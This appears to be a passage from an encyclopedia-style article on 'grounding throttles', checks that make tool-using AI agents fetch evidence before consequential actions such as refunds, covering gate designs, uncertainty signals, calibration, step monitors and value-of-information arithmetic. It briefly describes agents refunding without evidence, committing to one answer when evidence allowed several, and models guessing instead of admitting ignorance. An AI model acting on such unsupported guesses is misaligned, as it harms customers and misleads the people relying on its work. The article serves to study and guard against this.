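# Grounding throttles: making AI agents gather evidence before they act when uncertain

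## What a grounding throttle is

A grounding throttle, or *gate*, is a check that makes an AI agent stop and fetch outside information before it takes an action it is unsure about. An agent here is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and run office software. A recurring fault is that an agent issues a well-formed action without evidence to support it, such as a refund for a charge whose record it never opened. A grounding throttle blocks the refund until the agent has retrieved the record.

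"Grounding throttle" is not a standard term. Google Cloud uses "grounding" for tying a model's output to sources that someone can check, and a throttle limits a flow, here of actions. Researchers study the idea under other names that only partly overlap. In uncertainty-triggered retrieval, a model searches when its confidence drops. Confidence gating is a looser term for blocking anything with too low a confidence score. Pre-action verification covers checks that run just before an action takes effect, some of which gather no evidence. The oldest term, epistemic action, comes from cognitive science.

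### The agent loop and two kinds of action

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The user's request goes into a set of instructions for the model. The model replies with either a closing message or a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file". The *harness*, the software around the model, executes any tool call and returns the result, and the model runs again with that result added to its input. One request can lead to many rounds before a closing message ends the turn. The full record of steps, calls and results is the *trajectory*. A gate usually comes after the model proposes a call and before the harness executes it.

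An agent's tool calls can change things, so its closing message is often the least important product of a run. OpenAI notes that a coding agent's main output is frequently the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. A *consequential action* is a call that changes something outside the agent, such as a refund, a deletion or a sent message. An *information-gathering action* is a step that improves the evidence for a later choice, such as a search, a record lookup, a test or a question to the user.

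A version of this distinction came out of research on Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and found many that did not move the piece toward a good placement. For example, a player might move a falling piece to the left of the screen and then bring it back. This takes time and leaves the board unchanged, but the player may have learned something worth more than the delay. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, "performed to uncover information that is hidden or hard to compute mentally". Pragmatic actions bring the player physically closer to the goal. They chose Tetris partly because it leaves players so little time. If people use keystrokes to find things out even there, they probably do it almost everywhere.

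In October 2026 Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan applied the distinction to language-model agents in *Before Agents Decide*. They picture a Rubik's Cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time. However long the model reasons about the visible face, it can't know the colours on the others until something turns the cube. The paper lists three ways to improve the evidence. An agent can acquire missing evidence, transform existing evidence into a more revealing form, or probe a system to produce a response that no record contains yet. At a refund desk that might mean opening a charge record, splitting a monthly total into separate charges, or submitting the refund to a test copy of the payment system. Which of these is worth the resources it uses depends on the value of information, the expected gain to the later decision.

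Actions are classed as epistemic or pragmatic by their purpose, which Liu and colleagues warn does not show in an action's surface form. Effects are far easier for a harness to detect, so builders tend to sort tools by whether they change anything. The two classifications mostly agree. One exception is an email asking a customer which charge they meant, because it seeks information but can't be unsent.

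### Refunding charge C2

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to refund a duplicate charge, listed in the payment system as C2. This example comes from *From Evidence to Action* by Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), which introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark of such tasks. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, is currently eligible for a refund, and has the stated amount.

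Now suppose the agent opens the record of a different charge, C1, reads $49.99 there, and refunds $49.99 on C2, which really is an eligible duplicate for $49.99. The agent has used the right tool on the right charge with the right amount, the payment system reports success, and the customer has the money. But the trajectory contains no evidence about C2. According to Lin, Cao and colleagues, evidence belongs to the entity and state it describes, so C1's amount is not evidence of C2's, even when the two are equal.

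Their definition is short. Write R(a) for the set of facts that action a requires. Then

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a.

A fact counts as established when the task description or an earlier tool result gives evidence of it that is about the right entity and valid at the time of the action. A fact that is true in the database but missing from the trajectory is not established. A *supported action* is one that meets the condition, so the refund above is not supported.

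This definition is arguably too strict. Duplicates normally share an amount, so C1's record does make $49.99 more likely for C2, and a person might reasonably act on that. But although the refund happened to be correct, the same steps would have produced it if C2 had been a separate purchase at the same price. One lookup of C2's record would have distinguished the two cases. The definition can also be too lenient, because it considers only what information the agent had, and an agent can open C2's record and then ignore it.

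If the record shows that C2 is not a duplicate, the agent should decline. Declining counts as *investigated non-action* only after the agent has made the relevant checks. The result of one action can also support the next. If the refund returns the identifier R42 and the customer's notice must quote it, the notice becomes a supported action only after the refund has returned that value.

### Early versions

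The first gates of this kind were built for question answering. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with tool calls, the pattern most agents still follow. One of their variants already contained a gate: the model answered from memory many times, and if the most common answer made up fewer than half of the samples, the system switched to searching Wikipedia. On Fever, a fact-checking test, this variant got 64.6% right, against 60.4% for the vote among samples alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the check to each sentence as the answer was being written. Their system, FLARE, drafts the next sentence and looks at the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). If any probability falls below a threshold, the system searches and rewrites the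 sentence. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024) added an uncertainty trigger to a ReAct-style agent, with a human as the last resort. They reported better answers with far fewer tool calls. Reducing calls was one of their main aims, just as Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary retrieval. Gates based on this work can therefore let an agent skip a search as well as make it do one, and a wrongly skipped search is more serious when the agent is about to issue a refund than when it is answering a trivia question.

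### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts: a signal, a threshold, an information-gathering step, and a rule for letting the action proceed. Han and colleagues built a system with all four. Its signal is an uncertainty score, computed either from the token probabilities of the answer or from how many of nine further samples disagree with it. To set the threshold, they ran the model on training questions and kept the ones it got right (200 examples were enough). In their main experiments with token probabilities, they set the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of uncertainty on those correct answers. An answer more uncertain than 90% of the correct ones triggers a search of Wikipedia or Google. The system then scores the new answer the same way, accepts it if the score is low enough, and otherwise asks a human.

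If new questions resemble the old ones, that threshold will trigger an unnecessary search for about one correct answer in ten, because the quantile fixes that rate. The procedure does not control how often wrong answers fall below the threshold, because it sets the threshold using only correct answers. This second rate matters more for a gate on actions. A *missed trigger* is an unsupported action that passes because the gate did not fire, and a *needless trigger* is a firing on an action that already had support.

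Moving the threshold trades one for the other. FLARE never searches at a threshold of 0 and searches at every sentence at a threshold of 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to actions on a computer screen. A model that reads images and text judges whether the action should run now, and the gate blocks it when the probability of "no" reaches a set level. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured such a trade-off for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Checking only that a command parsed and that its program existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Also checking the command's options caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Althoubi's checker does not judge whether the intended change is the correct one, so a similar checker at the refund desk would approve a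 well-formed refund order for the wrong charge.

The release rule gets less attention than the threshold, and it probably deserves more. Once FLARE has searched and rewritten a sentence, it keeps the new version whatever its token probabilities are. Under the same rule, an agent unsure about C2 could run a search, receive C1's record, and go ahead with the refund. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the methods it surveys, most of which settle whether to call a tool but not what to do about errors in its output. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Its controller releases an action only when the action would be safe under every possibility it still treats as plausible. Otherwise it runs the most useful available probe and tests again. When no probe is worth running, it defers, escalates to someone else or abstains. A gate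 without such an exit can keep an agent searching indefinitely for evidence that does not exist.

### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence score is *calibrated* when it matches how often the agent is right. Of the actions given 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the confidence and Y equals 1 for a correct action. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this is a weaker property than it sounds. An agent that gets 80% of refunds right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a gate that requires 75% confidence would let every wrong refund through, and one that requires 85% would stop every refund. To be useful, the score must also be lower for wrong actions than for correct ones.

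The kind of uncertainty the score reflects also matters. Available information can remove *epistemic uncertainty* but not *aleatoric uncertainty*. An agent's uncertainty about whether C2 is a duplicate is epistemic, because C2's record settles it. Its uncertainty about whether the customer will dispute next month's bill is aleatoric, because no information available today can settle it. A gate that fires on aleatoric uncertainty sends the agent looking for evidence it cannot find.

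The textbook way to separate the two is to imagine many models that all fit the training data. The total uncertainty (entropy) of their pooled prediction equals the average uncertainty within each model, which is the aleatoric part, plus a term for how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic part. A deployed agent usually runs on one model, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part that comes from missing knowledge. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles of fine-tuned variants.

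In practice, the border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the tools available. The survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues classifies an ambiguous request as aleatoric, but a question to the customer would often clear it up, so the ambiguity is epistemic if that term covers whatever obtainable information would remove. The survey acknowledges that an agent can sometimes reduce the noise in an unreliable tool by repeating the query. Its practical advice, to ask the user about an unclear request and look up a missing fact, holds under either label. A single uncertainty score cannot show which of these the agent needs to do.

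### Two designs

An *uncertainty-triggered gate* fires when the agent's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. An *evidence-required gate* fires whenever a listed fact is missing from the record, however sure the agent is.

The agent that has read only C1 might still be 97% confident in the refund. An uncertainty-triggered gate that requires 90% confidence would let the refund through, which is a missed trigger. An evidence-required gate would search the trajectory for C2's status, eligibility and amount, find none of them, and block the refund. If the agent had instead read all three facts in C2's record, but odd wording in the request had lowered its confidence to 70%, the uncertainty-triggered gate would fire needlessly and the evidence-required gate would allow the refund. Better calibration would not prevent the missed trigger in the first case, because an agent that is right 97%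 of the time when it reports 97% confidence can still have no evidence about C2.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studied agents that wrote down which answers they thought possible on each turn and had been trained to act on what they wrote. On about half of the turns where an agent listed only one answer, the evidence still allowed several. The agents committed on 95% of those turns, compared with 98% when the evidence allowed only the listed answer. This kind of training encourages commitment, so other agents may hold back more. But a gate that used these lists to detect uncertainty would almost never have fired when an agent had settled on one answer too early, which is when it was most needed.

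The PreconditionGateAgent in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) is about as simple as an evidence-required gate can be. The agent has all its tools and chooses its own steps, but it cannot make a call that writes data until a verification has succeeded. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies a layer of fixed, read-only checks that run before each state-changing call. One example reads the database to see whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, and another tests whether the agent has read a record before writing to it. The eligibility check blocks cancellations that break the rule, but it allows a correct guess because it reads the database whether or not the agent has. Of the two, only the read-before-write check tests whether the agent had evidence for its action, and it must also confirm that the agent read the right record.

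The weakness of evidence-required gates is that someone has to list the required evidence. Three facts are enough for a simple refund, but nobody could write the list for "tidy up the shared drive". Even a list that looks complete may omit something important, such as whether the customer's bank has already returned the money. An uncertainty-triggered gate needs no list, so it may be the only option for open-ended work.

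The designs can also work together. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner for simulated household tasks that stores observed facts separately from the model's predictions. The planner checks the environment when a prediction is uncertain and uses confident predictions to discard unpromising plans, but it commits to a plan based only on observed facts. Qu proves that the chance of a committed plan being feasible is at least 1 − Σ ε(p), where ε(p) is the largest chance that the lookup of fact p returned a wrong value. With three lookups that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, that chance is at least 97%. The model's own predictions do not enter the sum. Under this scheme, a guess that C2 was for $49.99 could help the agent choose which record to open first, but the agent could not release the refund based on that guess. The proof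 assumes that the facts known at the start are correct and that the verifier is sound, meaning that any plan that passes on true facts is feasible. A precondition that the planner never listed can make the verifier unsound, and the sum does not account for that error.

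## Estimating how unsure the agent is

An uncertainty-triggered gate compares an uncertainty score with a threshold. Researchers derive the score from the probabilities the model gives its own tokens, how much repeated attempts differ, the model's assessment of its own answer, or the activity inside the network. All of these measure the model, so the agent still has to open the record to learn anything about charge C2.

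The signals differ a lot in how much computation they need. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) give the most useful figures in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They computed 14 signals at every step of two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, which anyone can download and run. On tasks in simulated apps, one step of the Gemma agent took about 7,500 tokens, nearly all of them input.

### Token probabilities

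A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one. Let pᵢ be the probability of the token it chose at position i. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output, but the product shrinks as the output grows, so a long correct answer can look worse than a short wrong one. Perplexity corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

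where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every chosen token a probability of 1. Entropy takes in the tokens the model didn't choose as well. At a single position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each.

Averaging over all the tokens in a call can hide uncertainty about the one that matters. Suppose a refund call is 20 tokens long and the model is certain of every token except the digit in "C2", where it gives "2" and "1" a probability of 0.5 each. The perplexity of the call is about 1.04 and its average entropy is 0.05 bits. Both are close to the values for complete certainty, although the model is equally likely to refund either charge. The lowest token probability, which FLARE's trigger uses, is 0.5 and does reveal the uncertainty.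 However, a harmless, evenly split choice between "Hi" and "Hello" in an email gets the same score.

Four of the 14 signals use pointwise mutual information, which is the difference between a token's log-probability with the context and without it. A low value means that the agent would have written much the same action without the context, so the signal is useful for checking grounding. But an amount copied from C1's record also gets a high value, because it depends on the context, even though it comes from the wrong part.

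Probabilities and entropies require no extra tokens, since the model computes them anyway. Pointwise mutual information adds a pass over the action alone, about 150 tokens on the Gemma agent. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities these measures need, but a commercial service may return only text. Li and colleagues restricted their study to open-weight agents for this reason.

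Uncertainty is also harder to estimate when an agent reasons in writing before it acts. Once the agent has written that C2 is the duplicate and that it will refund C2, the tokens of the call follow almost automatically, and their probabilities mostly reflect how closely the call matches the reasoning. Any real doubt arose several sentences earlier, so a gate that checks only the call will miss it.

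### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling partly avoids this by having the model reason afresh each time. The harness sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in token choice, groups the outputs that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy across the groups. Without the grouping, "yes" and "it is a duplicate" would count as disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this measure, called semantic entropy, in 2023. Proposed tool calls are easier to group because the harness can compare tool names and arguments, but it must not execute any of the drafts.

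Take ten samples on the question "is C2 a duplicate?", with seven for yes and three for no. The entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

not far below the 1-bit maximum for two answers. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is 0 bits, and it is 0 bits even if all ten are wrong.

Ten samples are also few. If the model answers "no" a tenth of the time and "yes" otherwise, all ten samples will still be "yes" in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and the gate will detect no disagreement. Taking more samples makes that less likely, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

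Sampling needs only the model's text output, so it works with almost any model, as long as the service allows some randomness. It also takes the most computation of any signal. Nine extra samples of a 7,500-token step come to nearly 68,000 tokens if the model rereads its context each time, although caching the processed context removes most of that. Li and colleagues left sampling out of their study because it needs several generations at every step.

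### The model's assessment of its own answer

The simplest way to build an uncertainty signal is to prompt the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. This works with any model, but the ratings may carry little information. When Li and colleagues tried it, the Gemma agent gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so no threshold can separate the good steps from the bad ones among those.

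P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids asking for a number. The harness shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model gives to the token "True". Since some probability goes to other words, a second version divides by the total for the two expected replies:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If the model gives 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the second version is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Unlike stated confidence, P(True) needs access to token probabilities, but it gives a finer scale than the stated confidence of a model that keeps writing 1.0.

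Both methods have the model check its own output from the same context. If it confused C1's record with C2's when drafting the refund, it will probably repeat the mistake when reviewing the draft. A review question that points to the evidence ("which record shows this amount?") may work better, but a builder who adds one has started to write an evidence-required gate.

### Probes of hidden states

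As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from that list. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, score = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and the weights w are fitted to examples with known answers. Running a trained probe takes little computation because the model produces the hidden state anyway. But each model needs its own probe, and using one requires access to the hidden states, which for commercial models usually only their makers have.

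*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, July 2026) proposes two probes that separate missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. Both use a single forward pass, so the model processes the question once and no sampling is needed. One probe predicts how many times the fact occurred in the model's training text, and a low count indicates missing knowledge. The other predicts the entropy of the competing versions of the fact in that text.

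Dey and colleagues use football coaches as examples. They would have the system retrieve the name of the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, because it may hardly appear in the training text. They would have the model reason for longer about Chelsea, because the text strongly links several coaches to the club and the model must pick the most recent. This is sensible for facts that don't change. For facts that do, longer reasoning can find the latest coach in the training text but not one the club hired last week, so a lookup would be the safer response to both kinds of uncertainty.

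Dey and colleagues have not yet tested the probes. In a preliminary experiment, they used two existing signals, semantic entropy and a learned score based on token entropy, to decide when Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, should retrieve documents for factual questions. Retrieval triggered by semantic entropy improved results by 5.9% over answering from memory and by 3.3% over retrieving every time. With the learned score, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%. Selective retrieval can beat constant retrieval, at least for an old model answering trivia questions, but it is still unknown whether a single pass can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

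The first probe would also need changes before it could guard a refund. It predicts how often something occurs in the training text, and charge C2 never occurs there. The probe should therefore indicate missing knowledge both before and after the agent reads C2's record, because reading the record does not change the training text.

The table lists what each signal requires. The token-use figures are for the Gemma agent in Li and colleagues' study, where the agent's own step took 7,529 tokens.

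| Signal | Access | Extra tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Token probabilities | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | Token probabilities | 150 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 33 with a cache, 7,559 without |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 75 with a cache, 7,604 without |
| Repeated samples | Text only | One more generation per sample (not measured) |
| Hidden-state probe | Inside of the network, plus labelled examples | Almost none (not measured) |

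### Confident errors

An uncertainty trigger cannot detect an error that the model makes with full confidence. Suppose that on 60 of 100 wrong refunds, the agent's ten samples all agreed. A threshold on entropy can catch at most the other 40. Lowering the threshold won't help, because those 60 already have the lowest possible entropy, the same as the agent's most reliable correct refunds, so a threshold low enough to stop them would stop every refund. Adding more uncertainty signals helps when one is high while another is low, but they all depend on the same model and context, so a misread record can make them all falsely low at once.

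There is some evidence on how readily current models admit ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

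Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

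These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 79%, and a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon answers only 48% correctly but gets just 2% wrong. A harness that relied on these models to report when they don't know an answer would detect nearly all of Argon's gaps but fewer than half of Fable's.

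The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, on an older set of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% at high effort in October and now shares the lowest rate, 4%, at medium effort. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, so a model evidently doesn't need to know much to decline to guess. Anyone who builds a gate that relies on a model admitting ignorance should remeasure how often it does so after changing the model or its settings.

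A model may guess even when it gives its answer a low probability, though, and token probabilities or repeated samples could then reveal the uncertainty. The benchmark also tests memory, whereas a refund agent works mostly from records. Its main lesson for gates is that a model's failure to mention uncertainty is weak evidence that it has the relevant knowledge.

### From one step to many

A refund depends on everything the agent did before it. Lin, Lan and colleagues, whose survey also includes experiments on agent trajectories, show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration over the whole run. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence at each of ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each, so every step is perfectly calibrated. The chance that it gets all ten steps right can still vary widely, even though its reported confidence stays the same. If errors occur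 independently, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each run is either right throughout or wrong throughout, because an early misreading makes every step wrong, the chance is 90%. If every run contains exactly one error, at a step that varies from run to run, the chance is zero.

In the real runs they studied, errors at different steps were linked, as one would expect when each step builds on the agent's earlier output. An agent that mistakes C1 for C2 at its second step will go on to check the eligibility and amount of the wrong charge, and may well grow more confident as the checks succeed. In this case, multiplying the confidence of the steps together is misleading, and so is using only the confidence of the last step.

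Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Lin, Lan and colleagues apply it at checkpoints along the trajectory as well as at the end. They tested four models over runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that knew only the step number. That is a low bar for a signal that is supposed to control refunds.

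They also found that pooling all the checkpoints can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run. Suppose an agent always states a 70% chance of success, and that 80% of its early checkpoints and 60% of its late ones come from runs that succeed. With equal numbers of each, the pooled success rate is 70%, so the calibration error is zero. But the agent is overconfident by ten percentage points late in the run, when it tends to issue the refund.

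An agent's confidence that it needs a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be wrong in opposite directions. The first is a prediction about what would happen without a lookup, while the second also depends on what the lookup returned and how the agent interpreted it. Suppose an agent puts the chance that it needs C2's record at 20%, when half of such refunds would go wrong without it. After opening a record, it trusts the contents completely and reports 95% confidence, but it is right only 80% of the time because some lookups return the wrong charge. Scaling both numbers down would improve the second but make the first worse, so a builder has to calibrate them separately. Part of the second error comes from noise in the tool, which Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that a model can't estimate by introspection.

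### Intervening where the agent is unsure

Even a perfect forecast of failure would not settle when to interrupt an agent, because some failures are beyond rescue and some interruptions cause new ones. Li and colleagues measured this directly. They took 932 tasks from three benchmarks: AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated store. Each of the two agents attempted every task once, which produced 1,864 trajectories. Li and colleagues then went back to every step except the last, replayed the run up to that point, inserted a message into the agent's context, and let it finish. With four kinds of intervention, this came to about 82,000 re-run continuations. For intervention m at step t of trajectory τ, the outcome is

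Δₘ(τ, t) = S(τ with the intervention) − S(τ)

where S is the task score between 0 and 1.

In the first intervention, reflection, the agent's own model reviews what it has confirmed and what it has only assumed. In the second, a critic inspects a copy of the environment and returns a critique with a corrected next step, or nothing if it finds no fault. In the third, a stronger model writes the next action. In the fourth, memory-based guidance, an adviser receives a note of mistakes the agent made on other tasks and suggests what to do next.

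The signals carried information about failure. A classifier that combined all 14 over a completed AppWorld run identified failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.73, the classifier ranks about 27 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. It also uses the whole run, so a gate that must decide halfway through would have less information.

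No single signal reliably located the step where an intervention would help. P(True) came closest, but its ranking of steps barely matched the ranking by measured benefit from memory-based guidance, with a median correlation within a failed run of 0.15 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For every signal, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. Yet P(True) was among the weakest detectors of failure on Gemma, and on Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Builders commonly choose a signal by how well it predicts failure, so they may discard the one that best indicates where to intervene.

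An agent may benefit most from help before the step where it goes wrong. Li and colleagues labelled steps as correct or incorrect in hindsight and found that the first error in a recoverable run lay in its last third, whereas the most helpful interventions came in the middle. Perhaps the agent had by then missed something that it needed later. If so, a gate that runs only at the refund call can still block a bad refund, but the best time to send the agent for evidence may have passed.

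On AppWorld, intervening at a random step in otherwise successful runs lowered their completion rate by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the intervention. Some loss was inevitable because runs with full scores can't improve, but the drops were large. A needless trigger can therefore make an agent fail a task it would have completed, as well as waste time. However, these interventions told the agent what to do or how to think, and a plain record lookup might disturb it less.

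Li and colleagues used the re-run outcomes to train a monitor called VoS ("value of steering"). At each step, VoS uses all 14 signals and the step number to predict the benefit of intervening. It intervenes only when the prediction passes a threshold that limits how many successful runs it disturbs. It always uses memory-based guidance, because choosing a different intervention for each step brought no improvement. The researchers tested VoS in 12 settings, covering both agents and all three benchmarks, with the monitor working either during the run or after it. VoS improved the score in every setting, by 1.0 to 25.9 points and by 7.8 on average, and beat the best of five earlier uncertainty-triggered methods in 11 of them. By contrast, intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

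The average slightly overstates how well the monitor would work as a gate. In half of the settings, VoS worked offline. It examined a finished run, rolled it back to the chosen step and let the agent try again, which isn't possible with a refund that has left the account. The six settings in which VoS acted during the run average 6.9 points, against 8.7 for the offline ones. Training VoS also requires re-running the agent from every step, separately for each agent, type of task and intervention, so a company would first need a realistic copy of its payment system.

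None of the four interventions was plain retrieval. The critic is the closest to a grounding throttle, since it reads the live state of the apps before judging the agent's work. On the Gemma agent, a monitor that used the critic gained 2.2 points on AppWorld when it worked offline and 0.2 when it worked during the run, compared with about 4.5 for memory-based guidance in both cases. That is weak evidence against looking things up, because the critic gave the agent a verdict and a corrected step instead of sending it to gather evidence. The scoring also doesn't measure whether the agent had evidence for its actions. AppWorld's tests check the final state of the apps, so an agent that refunded C2 based on C1's record would pass if the refund happened to be correct, and a monitor trained on such scores would learn not to intervene.

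## Deciding when to look before acting

A gate triggered by uncertainty needs a threshold, which should depend on what happens if the agent is wrong. A 10% chance of error hardly matters for a search that the agent can repeat, but it is far too high for a large payment. Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold based on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and what resources a check would use.

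### What a check is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, worked out the method in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most a decision maker should pay is the difference between the result they expect with the clairvoyant's help and the result they expect without it. For an agent that wants to keep its losses low, this becomes

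value of a check = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a) | result] ]

where L(a) is the loss from action a and E is an average over what the agent thinks possible. The first term is the expected loss from the best action available now. In the second term, the agent sees the result of the check before it chooses, and the outer average covers all the results it might see. The check is worth making if its value exceeds its cost.

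Suppose the refund agent has settled C2's eligibility and amount, and thinks there is a 90% chance that C2 is a duplicate. A wrong refund costs the company $50. Refusing to refund a real duplicate costs $20 in complaints and repeated contact, and checking C2's record costs $0.50 in computation and delay.

| Action | Loss if C2 is a duplicate (90%) | Loss if it is not (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
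| Refund | $0 | $50 | $5 |
| Refuse | $20 | $0 | $18 |

Without a check, the agent should issue the refund and accept an expected loss of $5. With a perfect check, it would refund every duplicate, refuse everything else and lose nothing. The check is therefore worth $5, or $4.50 after its cost.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not C2 is a duplicate. In 1 case in 100, C2 is not a duplicate but the check indicates that it is, and the agent issues a wrong refund. This adds 0.01 × $50 = $0.50 to the expected loss. In 9 cases in 100, C2 is a duplicate but the check indicates that it isn't, and the agent wrongly refuses a refund. This adds 0.09 × $20 = $1.80. The check therefore reduces the expected loss from $5 to $2.30, so it is worth $2.70, or $2.20 after its cost.

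A check that is right 75% of the time has no value here because it can't change the agent's decision. Even after a negative result, C2 would have a 75% chance of being a duplicate. The expected loss would then be $12.50 for refunding and $15 for refusing, so the agent would issue the refund whatever the result. The check has to be right more than about 78% of the time to change the decision, and more than about 80% to justify its $0.50 cost.

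Howard pointed out that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real check. This limit is useful because it is much easier to calculate than the value of a real check. If a perfect answer about C2 would be worth less than $0.50, a builder can skip the lookup without estimating how accurate it is.

The same arithmetic gives the threshold for acting without checking. If the check is perfect, refunding at once is better only if (1 − p) × $50 is less than $0.50, where p is the probability that the refund is right, so p must be above 0.99. If a wrong action costs $50,000 and the check still costs $0.50, p must be above 0.99999.

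No uncertainty signal in the previous section can measure confidence that precisely. When the stakes are high and checking takes little effort, it is practical to check every time, as an evidence-required gate does. An uncertainty trigger makes more sense when the stakes are moderate or checking takes a lot of effort.

Overconfidence can also cost more than underconfidence. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence when the true figure is 90% will value the check at $0.25, skip it, and give up an expected saving of $4.50. An agent that reports 90% when the true figure is 99.5% will make a check it should have skipped and lose only $0.25 on average. A builder who doesn't trust the score should therefore set the threshold so that the agent checks more often, provided the check is cheap. The cost of the check should include the risk that interrupting the agent makes it fail a task it would have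 completed, which Li and colleagues found can happen when they inserted advice into successful runs.

### Uncertainty is not value

A perfect check of C2 is worth the most, about $14.29, when the chance of a duplicate is about 71% and refunding and refusing have equal expected losses. The agent is most uncertain at 50%, but the check is worth only $10 there, because the agent would refuse the refund with an expected loss of $10.

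Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest competing bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid was 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that, and learning the competing bid would add 27/96. The competing bid has only twice the range of the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below its competitor. Knowing its cost helps the company avoid some unprofitable contracts but does little to help it win good ones.

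Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. A gate that evaluates lookups one at a time can therefore miss a pair of lookups that is worth making.

Howard criticised attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information to decisions. In Shannon's theory, two equally likely events carry the same amount of information, even if one is losing all your assets on the stock market and the other is having whale steak for supper. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same criticism to language-model agents that choose questions by information gain alone. Its method instead estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's final action.

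Liu and colleagues write Howard's rule for agents as

e* = argmax { E[V(Iₑ)] − c(e) }

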